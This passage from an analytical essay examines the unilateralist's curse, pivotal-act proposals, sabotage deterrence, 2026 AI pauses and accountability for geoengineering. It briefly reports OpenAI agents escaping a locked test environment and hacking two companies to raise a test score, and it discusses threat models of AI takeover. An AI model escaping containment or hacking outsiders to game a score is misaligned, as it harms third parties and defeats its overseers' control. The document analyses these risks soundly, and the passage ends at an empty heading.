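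Another remedy is for each actor to adjust its own judgement, as experienced bidders in auctions do when they bid less than they think the object is worth. An actor's decision makes a difference only if all the others hold back, so the actor should estimate the act's value assuming that all the others thought it a bad idea. In a version of the model where the true value is uncertain, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best rule for two actors is to go ahead only if each one's own estimate exceeds 0.54. For four actors the threshold is 1, and for five the same formula gives about 1.13. The actors don't need to communicate, but they have to know roughly how many of them there are and how large their errors tend to be.

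Finally, the actors can keep their own beliefs but defer to the group on whether to act. Almost any rule for choosing who decides would work. Bostrom and colleagues consider letting the tallest person decide, but recommend following existing laws and customs, holding a majority vote, or imagining the result of a vote if a real one is impossible.

| Rule for five actors | Harmful act (−1) happens | Beneficial act (+1) happens |
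|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | Over 99% |
| One chosen in advance decides | 16% | 84% |
| Each waits for an estimate above 1.13 | 8% | 95% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All average their estimates | 1% | 99% |

A vote prevents nearly all the harmful acts but also blocks a few good ones. However, a vote among only those able to act excludes everyone else who would bear the consequences. It may also favour enthusiasts, since people who thought an act was a bad idea had less reason to get the means to do it. AI could weaken this bias if it made the means so easy to acquire that sceptics had them too.

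### Whether history favours unilateralists

The principle of conformity seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped arguing that the Earth goes round the Sun, which Bostrom and colleagues themselves call embarrassing. They concede that the world might not have been better off if people had always followed the principle, because much of what we now call progress began with dissenters whom most of their contemporaries opposed.

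The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its case on this concession and points out that the 2016 article dropped the example of Galileo. It adds examples such as Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It also argues that punishment, loyalty to friends and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already discourage people from breaking ranks, and that a general rule of deference would add another obstacle.

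The model assumes that everyone has the same aim, so several of these examples do not fit it. Slaveholders' opposition to Tubman did not come from a different estimate of the common good. One reader of the essay makes a similar objection about Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Many of the officials who could have leaked the papers had taken part in what the papers revealed. Bostrom and colleagues suggest another solution, which is to include the public in the imagined vote.

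They also offer explanations for the historical record. Successful rebels may be easier to remember than failed ones like Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Another possibility is that past societies were so hostile to dissent that the curse usefully counteracted that hostility. If the hostility has faded, as they think it largely has in science, the curse may now do more damage than it did in Galileo's time.

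Suppose in the model that every good act is worth +1, every bad one is worth −1, and any of five actors can go ahead alone. Compared with a majority vote, this rule lets through about 3 more of every 100 good acts and 55 more of every 100 bad ones, so it is better only if more than about 95 percent of the proposed acts are good. Compared with giving each actor a veto, it is better whenever more than half are good. The institutions that Galileo faced were closer to a veto than to a majority vote, so his success is a good argument against letting any authority block new ideas, but a weak one against consulting other people who share the same aim.

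Stuart Armstrong accepts the theory of the unilateralist's curse but doubts that the curse matters everywhere. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016), he argues that society already has ways to manage it. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. Markets benefit from entrepreneurs who try ideas that most people consider worthless. He thinks a single city is very unlikely to start a geoengineering project against the world's objections, because countries have long experience negotiating such matters.

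Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where these safeguards are missing, which he says is the case for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. Leaded petrol, for example, did enormous harm partly because governments in the 1920s were not equipped to regulate pollution. Evidence about rare disasters is scarce, so estimates vary widely, which means larger errors in the model. In 2016 he thought future AI would fall into all three categories.

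### How AI changes the numbers

AI could make more actors capable of the same harmful act, which raises the chance that at least one of them carries it out, but it could also improve their forecasts, which lowers that chance. If better analysis halved the standard deviation of their errors to 0.5, the chance that at least one of five actors carries out the act would fall from 58 percent to 11 percent. If the number of capable actors then rose to 38, the chance would return to 58 percent. The number could easily rise by more than that in software, but better forecasts may matter more in projects that need a fleet of aircraft.

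With a single clear leader, the curse disappears, but that actor would still carry out the harmful act 16 percent of the time. A leader could make the same mistake with a pivotal act, meaning a single intervention intended to end the danger from other AI projects.

The formula also assumes that the actors make independent mistakes. That assumption may fail if they all consult the same AI model, or different models trained on similar data. In the next table, the correlation is the share of the errors' variance that comes from a common source. The true value is −1 and each actor's own error has a standard deviation of 1, as before.

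| Correlation between errors | One actor | Any of five | Any of twenty | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 58% | 97% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 41% | 65% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 16% | 26% | 34% | 15% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Correlated errors weaken the unilateralist's curse because twenty actors who all make the same mistakes are no more likely to err than one actor. But correlated errors also weaken the main remedy, voting, which works because actors usually make different mistakes. If all the voters rely on the same flawed forecast, the majority will repeat its error. A majority vote is still safer than independent action at every correlation below 1, but it gives much less protection than the number of voters suggests.

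Relying on the shared model may still reduce harm overall if it is much more accurate than its users. A government that wanted a useful second opinion would need to get it from people or systems with different evidence and methods, not from another copy of the same model.

### The horsepox paper

In January 2018, Noyce, Lederman and Evans published a paper in *PLOS ONE* on how they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from pieces of DNA made to order. They hoped the work would lead to a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics feared that the paper would make it easier for someone to bring back smallpox.

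*Science* turned the paper down, partly because of the burden of assessing such research. *PLOS ONE*'s committee on research open to misuse later reviewed it and judged that its benefits outweighed its risks. Bostrom and colleagues had praised an agreement among scientific journals to screen papers for dangerous information, suggesting that it may have helped to lift the curse. But when each journal screens papers separately, one journal's caution makes little difference, because authors can keep submitting until they find the journal that is least worried.

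The case does not fit the model perfectly, because Lederman, who ran the company that paid for the research, had a commercial interest as well as a scientific one. It is also too early to say whether publication was a mistake. Nobody is known to have misused the paper, but that is weak evidence about a small chance of a disaster.

### Anthropic's lattice results

Anthropic consulted more widely before publishing its findings on lattice cryptography in November 2026. This kind of cryptography protects data with mathematical problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Governments are adopting it because it should resist future quantum computers. An unreleased Claude model had found a new quantum attack on some of these problems.

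Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on November 16, two weeks before publication, according to *Anthropic’s quantum research is a reason to pay attention, not a reason to worry* (Otto, 2026). Several of those cryptographers belonged to what became the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 specialists from universities and companies who serve in a personal capacity. According to Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the company had also shown an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method, to HAWK's designers in June, before making it public.

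The panel's report, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), came out on November 30, the same day as Anthropic's four papers. It found that the attack fell far short of breaking ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two American standards based on structured lattices. The attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against their smallest versions, and older attacks that need vastly fewer are already impractical. The result matters mainly for theory, because it means that enlarging such systems in a certain way would add much less security than cryptographers had believed.

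CIRG expected researchers to improve the attack soon, but did not know whether it would ever become practical. It advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards, use the highest security level they could, and combine methods based on different mathematics. On December 3 the US standards agency, NIST, said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, but urged organisations to switch to them much faster (NIST, 2026).

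Publication also had clear benefits. According to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), the other three papers support the security of lattice-based systems, and outside researchers can now examine all four. The process came close to the first remedy, which is to share evidence before acting. But the panel only advised, so Anthropic still decided whether to publish.

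Consulting others to escape the curse can increase the model's *N*, because everyone who receives a draft becomes able to disclose it. Rumours spread for two weeks before the release, including false claims that somebody had broken RSA, an older and widely used system. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, posted a coded fingerprint of the main paper's title so he could later prove he had known it, and another person used AI to guess the title from the fingerprint. An early version of *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) described Hoskinson as one of the cryptographers Anthropic had briefed. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes later wording that omits this, so it is unclear how Hoskinson learned the title.

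Even the creation of the panel added to the rumours. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, finds it ironic that people saw a panel meant to give calm advice as a sign of catastrophe. The leak did little damage because the attack was impractical. If the attack had been practical, criminals might have learned where to look from the same title.

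That danger was more serious for other discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government, consulted it about what to disclose, and withheld their methods. Since two companies found such weaknesses independently, others may too. Secrecy may only delay misuse, so its value depends on how quickly organisations replace the vulnerable systems.

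Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, objects that the public does not know which algorithms are affected and that the experts who could explain are staying quiet. Without reliable information, organisations may rush through expensive changes that cause outages. Soghoian also cites a Reuters report that the NSA has shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed that it get a "first look" at any future findings.

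Leaving the decision to one agency would remove the curse among American laboratories, as would any rule that picks a single decision-maker, even one that picks the tallest person. The outcome would then depend on that agency's judgement and interests, and the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them. The agency also has no authority over laboratories in other countries. Bostrom and colleagues foresaw that if everyone obeys national law, the country with the most favourable view of an act is the most likely to allow it, so the curse recurs among governments.

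## Proposals to end the AI race by one actor's intervention

A laboratory that withholds a dangerous discovery cannot stop another from publishing it. The race to build more powerful AI has the same problem on a larger scale. If one careless project could cause a catastrophe, safety requires mutual restraint, as it does with nuclear weapons.

Many people working in AI describe the race as a coordination problem. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories acknowledged that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

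The prisoner's dilemma fits the AI race only if each developer would rather race even when all the others hold back. A developer that expects a reckless race to destroy it too might prefer to slow down as long as its rivals did the same. Game theorists call this an assurance problem. It is easier to solve because nobody gains by cheating, but each developer still needs evidence that the others are holding back. In September, the head of Anthropic called on the industry to improve its models more slowly (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*), but the American and Chinese governments did not join in. Public agreement is easy to give, so it is weak evidence that these companies would hold back.

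### Yudkowsky's argument for a pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* traces the term "pivotal act" to an article in which he applied it to "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The term spread after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021, and many people learned it from context without reading the definition. They usually use it to mean a single intervention in which the first developer of very powerful AI ends the danger from other AI projects. Under Yudkowsky's definition, delaying rivals for a few years does not qualify unless somebody uses the time to remove the danger permanently.

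The argument for such an act has three premises:

1. **One failure is enough.** A single project that loses control of a sufficiently powerful AI could kill everyone, and nobody would get a second try.
2. **Agreement will come too late.** As chips and knowledge spread, more and more developers will be able to build such an AI, and governments will not stop them all in time.
3. **One act can prevent the failure.** The first developer with a powerful AI that it can control could use it to stop every other project.

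Supporters conclude that this developer should act, whether or not others agree. A single best effort could then solve a problem that would otherwise require mutual restraint.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the number of projects affects the risk. If each of ten projects independently had a 2 percent chance per year of a fatal failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 18 percent in the first year and 64 percent over five years. Cutting the number of projects to two would lower the five-year figure to 18 percent. Making all ten projects five times safer would have the same effect without shutting any down. Even at that lower rate, ten projects would have an 87 percent chance of at least one failure over fifty years, which is why Yudkowsky wanted a permanent solution.

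Yudkowsky also argued that no weak AI could carry out a pivotal act, because any system able to stop every rival project would be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe itself. To show how much power such an act would require, he gave the example of destroying the specialised chips that AI projects need, but he did not present this as a plan.

### What the intention does before anyone acts

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch agrees that an unsafe project could cause extinction, and that one probably would if the world let every project continue. But in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch (2022) rejects the conclusion that the leading laboratory should stop the others by force. Much of his argument concerns the years before that laboratory could act.

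A laboratory with such a plan would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as opponents. Other institutions would trust it less and avoid working with it. Rivals would eventually learn of the plan, perhaps from employees who changed jobs, and fear for their property and even their safety. They would have more reason to race and take risks, so the plan could make a catastrophe more likely even if the laboratory never carried it out.

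Critch also expects trouble inside the laboratory. As it grew, colleagues would start to suspect new employees who questioned the plan. If the laboratory got a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves, which would leave little time to check whether the AI was safe. They might easily be too optimistic about its safety, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. In a second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022), he adds that people willing to break into other companies' property for the greater good might do the same to their employer. An employee who disagreed with management could steal the AI and use it against the company. The rest of society would have at least as much reason to worry about such people as their employer would.

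These are predictions about how people behave, and in 2022 Critch knew of no successful laboratory that had adopted such a plan and could serve as a test. Some supporters of pivotal acts say that nobody should found a company to carry one out, but that a responsible developer that finds itself able to do so should go ahead. This weaker rule would spare the developer years of hiring people for a fight, but it would not reassure rivals much, since they would know that whoever got ahead might shut them down.

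### A pivotal outcome without a single act

Critch wants the world to change course. He calls the result a pivotal outcome and argues that many institutions could bring it about together. His example is a much more secure internet combined with a network of devices that could shut down computers running dangerous AI. If one laboratory built the whole system and imposed it on everybody, that would be a pivotal act. Instead, several states and companies could each design, build or install part of it. They could proceed in stages and would cause less alarm.

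Critch thinks that humanity should be able to shut down an AI in an emergency, but that AI developers should not be the ones planning it. A developer could help by showing its most worrying results to influential outsiders, who might then support regulation. Events in 2026 partly support this. Axios reports that Anthropic's disclosure of what Claude Mythos could do pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. But controlling which models a company may release is much easier than getting every country to stop building them.

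Yudkowsky replied to the second essay by asking who would run this network, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he had chosen a frightening example to be frank about what any solution would involve, and that nobody could tell whether Critch's proposal was less frightening until Critch made it more specific. The objection is serious because, if the network had to cover every country, it would be a weakest-link good, meaning that a single refusal could defeat it.

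Others doubted that governments would act at all. A reader of Critch's first essay objected that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan" for people who cannot persuade the United Nations to care. Critics also noted that governments had not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, although its risks are easier to understand than those of AI. On this view, if institutions fail to act, the responsibility falls on whoever can. Another reader suggested, in a framing Critch liked, that any plan needs a mix of technical and political ability, and that a plan with less of one needs more of the other.

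Whether a single act is better than cooperation depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is without either. Suppose that chance is *R*. A plan succeeds and removes the danger with probability *p*, or backfires and causes the catastrophe with probability *h*. Otherwise it changes nothing. The chance of catastrophe is then

*h* + (1 − *h* − *p*)*R*

In the table, a laboratory acting alone is assumed to have a 50 percent chance of success and a 20 percent chance of causing the catastrophe. For a joint effort, the assumed chances are 25 percent and 2 percent.

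| Chance of catastrophe if nobody acts | If one laboratory acts | If many actors cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 17% |
| 40% | 32% | 31% |
| 90% | 47% | 68% |

With these invented figures, a pivotal act makes matters worse when the danger is fairly low but is a much better choice when catastrophe is almost certain. This helps explain why the idea appeals most to people like Yudkowsky who expect disaster by default. Critch's argument about intentions also changes the calculation. If the plan itself led rivals to race, raising *R* from 40 to 50 percent, the chance of catastrophe with a pivotal act would be 35 percent, clearly higher than with cooperation.

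### Deterrence by sabotage

Other states might not give the leading developer time to act. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a country racing for overwhelming superiority in AI would threaten its rivals' survival, because it could dominate them if it kept control of its AI and would endanger everyone if it lost control. They expect the rivals to sabotage the project before either could happen. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the threat of retaliation that discouraged nuclear war.

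In their account, rivals would start with espionage and, if necessary, escalate to secret sabotage, open cyberattacks and finally military strikes on data centres. Protecting a large project would be very hard. Building its data centres underground could take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the project would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers. Since each side could expect sabotage, none would try to dominate the others.

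Hendrycks and colleagues prefer this standoff to a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, and no country could be sure the others had stopped. They also reject a national project to build superintelligence first, because satellites would easily spot it and they think China would not wait passively for the United States to finish.

Detection is one difficulty, because a satellite can find a data centre but cannot reveal whether its computers are answering customers' questions or designing the next AI. The time available could also be very short. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a case in which AI systems that do their own research speed up progress tenfold. A project that escaped notice for three months would then gain two and a half years of ordinary progress.

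A state therefore has to decide before it knows how dangerous the project is. Suppose that it would lose *L* if the project led to domination or disaster, that sabotage would cost it *E*, including the risk of war, and that it puts the probability of the danger at *q*. It does better by attacking if

*qL* > *E*

If *L* is 100 and *E* is 10, the state attacks whenever it thinks the danger is more than 10 percent likely. About nine in ten of the projects it attacked near that threshold would have been harmless. If *E* is 80, it waits until it is 80 percent sure, and by then it may be too late. Nuclear deterrence mostly avoids this problem because a country retaliates after an unmistakable attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the harm.

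The same uncertainty creates a risk of escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are hard to predict, which would help a saboteur hide. But unnoticed sabotage would not deter anyone, and a government could mistake an ordinary failure for an attack and retaliate. To reduce such dangers, they recommend that states say in advance how they would respond, place data centres far from cities, and allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could check a site without revealing its secrets.

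Inspections require cooperation of the kind that Hendrycks and colleagues expect would be missing under a moratorium. They answer that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. This is plausible, but it means that deterrence might be stable only once rivals had agreed on a lot. Threats of counter-geoengineering are also hard to make believable, although a state could wait until the cooling had begun before acting.

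History gives limited support to the claim that sabotage would be the default. The paper compares covert sabotage to Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. It also mentions that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States decided not to, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A state may let a rival gain a dangerous technology because it fears the consequences of an attack more.

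Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would disable an AI before its developer could use it, which would make a pivotal act unlikely to succeed. But if rivals could not detect the project in time, a pivotal act could succeed by surprise, and fear of this would give every country another reason to race.

### From first developer to world government

An actor that wanted to prevent dangerous AI permanently would have to stop new projects as well as existing ones. It would have to oversee much of the world's computing for as long as the danger lasted and overrule governments that objected, which would make it hard to distinguish from a world government.

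The first developer of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, might gain the power to end the AI race alone without planning to. Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (January 2026) describes how this could happen. Somebody has to decide whose instructions the AGI will follow, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If the AGI then improved itself quickly enough, the project could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, enough to disarm other countries or prevent them from building similar systems. The project might choose to share its power, but nobody could force it to.

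Forethought presents this as one possibility among several and does not estimate how likely it is. It depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, and how well the project can manage without outside suppliers. Other countries could also threaten war or withhold essential chipmaking parts to get access to the AGI.

Forethought considers a private company the least likely actor to become a world government, because its own government could watch it and take it over. In June 2026, an order from a single US department was enough to make Anthropic switch off its two newest models. This supports Forethought's point, although Anthropic did not yet have an AI that could help it resist.

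Forethought argues that taking the possibility seriously strengthens the case for a project run jointly by several democratic governments. Each member could resist if another became authoritarian. The members would agree to renegotiate the arrangement after a fixed period, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat did, because nobody yet knows how to design a good world government. Larger countries would have more votes, but each country's share would be fixed so that it could not gain votes by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens.

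The note favours democracies over a vote of all countries, partly on the grounds that the United States is unlikely to give up so much power. It also cites a survey in 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the project, only 31 percent agreed.

Forethought recognises that countries outside the project might steal its AI, take shortcuts on safety or attack it. So it recommends giving them major benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. These assurances would be hard to make credible, because outsiders might lose their ability to punish a broken promise once the project succeeded. China would have good reason to doubt a promise from a coalition that excluded it, and that doubt makes the sabotage predicted by Hendrycks and colleagues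 more likely.

### What unilateral pauses achieved in 2026

A developer can also slow down alone, but this leaves rivals free to continue, so it is not a unilateral fix. The pauses of 2026 show how little one company's restraint can change the pace of the race.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 to respond to a particular failure, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its strongest models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

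Anthropic announced on November 30 that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better security for the model and better alignment, meaning that the model would more reliably do what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

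The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that Anthropic's announced delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. If the estimate is right, each week of Anthropic's delay postpones them by less than half a day, probably because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its competitors have not stopped. Anthropic thus bears most of the burden while the world gains little extra time, the same incentive that discourages a country from cutting its emissions alone.

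The estimate leaves out other benefits. Better security could prevent a theft, and a safer model is worth having even if it arrives on almost the same date. The delay might also encourage other companies to delay too, although a competitor could just as well use those weeks to catch up.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on improving later models. Amodei has proposed a longer wait of 60 to 90 days for AI companies generally. Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) tested both ideas in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI could speed up its own development. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because each new model starts another one, but it is limited because researchers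 can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing could gain an extra year or two, but a 60-day wait would gain only about four months.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day promise to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres per hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wants frontier AI development to stop. But if Anthropic stopped alone, other developers would continue.

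### Pacing together

After earlier slowdowns at Anthropic and OpenAI, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". When Anthropic suggested in June a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, it also said that the leading laboratories would have to take part and show that they had slowed. Anthropic offered few details, and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

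Supporters of joint pacing disagree about how many countries must take part. Lifland reads Amodei as believing that a slowdown within the United States could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks reducing them that far would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. The AI Futures Project has proposed a temporary joint pause by the United States and China. Its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic regulation might be a good place to start, since a government can apply it without waiting for a treaty.

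Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Because the pause is a unilateral opening offer, the plan's value depends on how China responds. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

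### Which premises the evidence supports

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies to get a better score on a security test. The incident shows that developers can lose control of AI systems they are trying to contain, but the damage was limited and OpenAI was able to respond. The claim that a single failure would be fatal therefore still rests on arguments about much more powerful AI.

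In 2022, supporters of pivotal acts expected agreement to come too late partly because they assumed that most organisations would not take the danger seriously. That reason is weaker now that many employees and several heads of leading companies are asking for a coordinated slowdown. Lack of time has become a stronger reason for pessimism, since they have little time to arrange a slowdown if Lifland and colleagues are right that AI will probably match the best human AI researchers in 2027.

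The claim that one act could prevent the failure has the least support. Nobody has publicly described an act that is both safe and sufficient. A lead of a few months leaves little time to prepare one in secret, and the developer would first need an AI it could trust with enormous power. The escape of OpenAI's agents suggests that developers are not close to building such an AI.

This claim is also in some tension with the claim that agreement is out of reach. An AI that could safely find and disable every rival project could probably also check whether rivals were keeping a treaty, as Hendrycks and colleagues hope future AI inspectors will. That would remove one of the main obstacles to an agreement, though governments would still have to want one.

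## Accountability for unilateral fixes

An actor that ends a shared danger on its own may still have to answer to the people it affects. Even if the fix works as intended, they can object that they never agreed to it, that they cannot correct or stop it, or that the actor keeps the power that made it possible. Resolving one objection may not resolve the others.

### Three complaints against a fix that works

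Lack of consent can be a serious complaint even before any cooling has taken place. Harvard researchers proposed an outdoor experiment called SCoPEx in northern Sweden, where many Saami people live. Indigenous opposition organised around the Saami Council was central to its cancellation, according to *Who opposes solar geoengineering*, an article by the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, which campaigns for a treaty against the technology. The experiment was far too small to change the climate, so much of the dispute was about who may develop such a technology at all. Such opposition can stop a university project more easily than a government programme that flies from the country's own airbases.

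Solar geoengineering illustrates the complaint about correction. Termination shock could prevent even people who gained control of a successful programme from ending it safely. In the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026), the legal scholar Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh warns of "a dependence that would bind generations to come". Those generations could not have consented to starting the programme, and by the time they could object, stopping it might do more harm than continuing.

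An actor can also keep the power it used for a fix after the problem is solved. Even if people repaired every flaw that Project Glasswing found, Anthropic would still have a model that could exploit other flaws. Users can reasonably object to this even if they don't expect the company to misuse the model, because their safety depends on the restraint of the company and of whoever runs it next. The objection is stronger for AI than for aircraft that spray particles, because an actor can redirect an AI workforce to almost any other task.

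### When acting first can be justified

Waiting for everyone's agreement also harms people. If a fix would prevent deaths, those who delay it decide for the people it would have saved, and those people did not consent either.

Giving everyone a veto also protects whatever arrangement already exists. *Solar Geoengineering and Democracy* (Horton, Reynolds and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a law that bans a factory from using a cheap but polluting process. If the owners could opt out, the pollution would continue. International climate talks have a similar weakness. The UN climate conference in Antalya ended in November 2026 without agreement on its main decision. According to the University of Amsterdam, the draft did not mention fossil fuels, and objections from the European Union, the Marshall Islands and others prevented its adoption. A veto can therefore leave the old rules in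 place even when the countries using it want faster action.

Sometimes people are owed help before a procedure is finished. Someone who sees a child drowning does not need the parents' permission to jump in. But this rescue is easy to justify because there is no time to ask and the parents would agree.

A simple model shows how much depends on urgency and reversibility. Suppose a good fix would bring a benefit of *h* a year and consultation would take *T* years. The fix has a probability *q* of being harmful, in which case it would do harm *L* if it stayed in place for good. Consultation would reveal this, but a share *s* of the harm would remain even if the actor then reversed the fix. Acting first and consulting afterwards is better if

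(1 − *q*)*hT* > *qsL*

The left side is the expected benefit lost by waiting, and the right side is the expected lasting harm from acting too early. With *h* = 1, *T* = 5, *q* = 0.2 and *L* = 100, the expected loss is 4 from waiting and 20*s* from acting first. Acting first is therefore better only if the actor could undo more than 80 percent of the harm. If the actor would refuse to reverse a bad fix, *s* is 1 and the expected loss from acting first is 20, five times the loss from waiting.

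The formula also assumes that people agree on what counts as a benefit. If they want different temperatures, there is no single *h* for the actor to estimate. And because the formula adds everyone's gains and losses together, it can favour an act that ruins a few people. Compensation would protect them and make the actor bear more of the cost of its mistakes.

The argument for acting first requires urgency, wide agreement on the goal, a way to reverse the act, and compensation for those it harms. Repairing a dangerous software flaw can come close to meeting these conditions. Solar geoengineering does not, because countries disagree about how much cooling they want and the programme becomes harder to end as the warming it masks grows. Urgency is also a weaker reason to skip consultation than it seems, because building the fleet to deliver the cooling would take years, and governments could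 consult each other during that time. Horton, Reynolds and colleagues observe that researchers have moved away from plans for a sudden emergency towards cooling that increases slowly, which leaves more time for consultation.

A pivotal act would fail even more clearly, because the people one developer had permanently disarmed could not reverse the act or claim compensation. The actor would also decide for itself whether there was an emergency. If several actors could make that judgement, the unilateralist's curse implies that the most alarmed one would act first.

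### Whether solar geoengineering is compatible with democracy

Some critics think that deploying solar geoengineering would be undemocratic even with international approval. In *Why solar radiation management geoengineering and democracy won't mix*, Szerszynski, Kearnes and colleagues (2013) build on the political theorist Langdon Winner's claim that some technologies require a certain kind of social organisation. The atomic bomb, for example, needs a strict chain of command and close surveillance. Szerszynski and colleagues argue that injecting particles into the stratosphere would similarly favour central, autocratic control, because its effects are global and nobody could opt out.

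Horton, Reynolds and colleagues reject this, arguing that the politics of a technology depend on choices people make while developing and using it. They add that predictions about a technology's political effects have often been wrong. For example, people once expected information technology to free them, and many now fear it as a tool of surveillance. Central decisions also need not be autocratic. Under the US Clean Air Act, for example, the federal government sets acceptable levels of air quality and the states carry out the policy.

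They also deny that democracy includes a right to opt out. Citizens who lose a vote still have to obey the law, because otherwise governments could not solve collective action problems. This is a good reply to the demand that everyone agree, but it depends on the losers having had a vote. A farmer in Bangladesh has no vote in the United States or China, so the reply does not justify a country acting alone.

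The two sides also disagree about responsibility for harm. Szerszynski and colleagues count access to legal redress as part of democracy, and argue that nobody could prove for certain that geoengineering had caused a particular drought. A court would need a computer model of the climate without geoengineering to decide who had lost, and that model would be uncertain. Horton, Reynolds and colleagues reply that scientists can increasingly estimate how much climate change raised the probability of an extreme event, and could do the same for geoengineering. A court might accept a probability as evidence, but two governments that trusted different models could still reach opposite conclusions.

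Consent may also lapse if the purpose changes. In 2012 somebody dumped 110 tonnes of iron sulphate into the sea off Canada, and people described the act as geoengineering, ocean restoration or a way to increase salmon numbers. Szerszynski and colleagues use the case to argue that it would be hard to agree on the goal of solar geoengineering or to hold anyone to that goal. Horton, Reynolds and colleagues answer that democratic policies often change their purpose. For instance, the international regime for managing whaling became a regime for ending it.

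Private interests are another concern. The British project SPICE abandoned a test of a delivery system in 2011, partly because of a patent application involving a member of the team. In 2018, Horton, Reynolds and colleagues argued that solar geoengineering offered less opportunity for private profit than other responses to climate change, because it would cost only $5 billion to $50 billion a year. Their argument looks weaker now that investors have put tens of millions of dollars into Stardust.

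Horton, Reynolds and colleagues have the better argument on the general question, partly because they claim only that democratic control is possible, not that it is likely. But they concede that deployment by one state or a few against the wishes of others would threaten democracy by denying people a meaningful part in decisions that greatly affect them. The two papers therefore disagree much more about joint deployment than about a unilateral fix.

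### Power that is hard to give back

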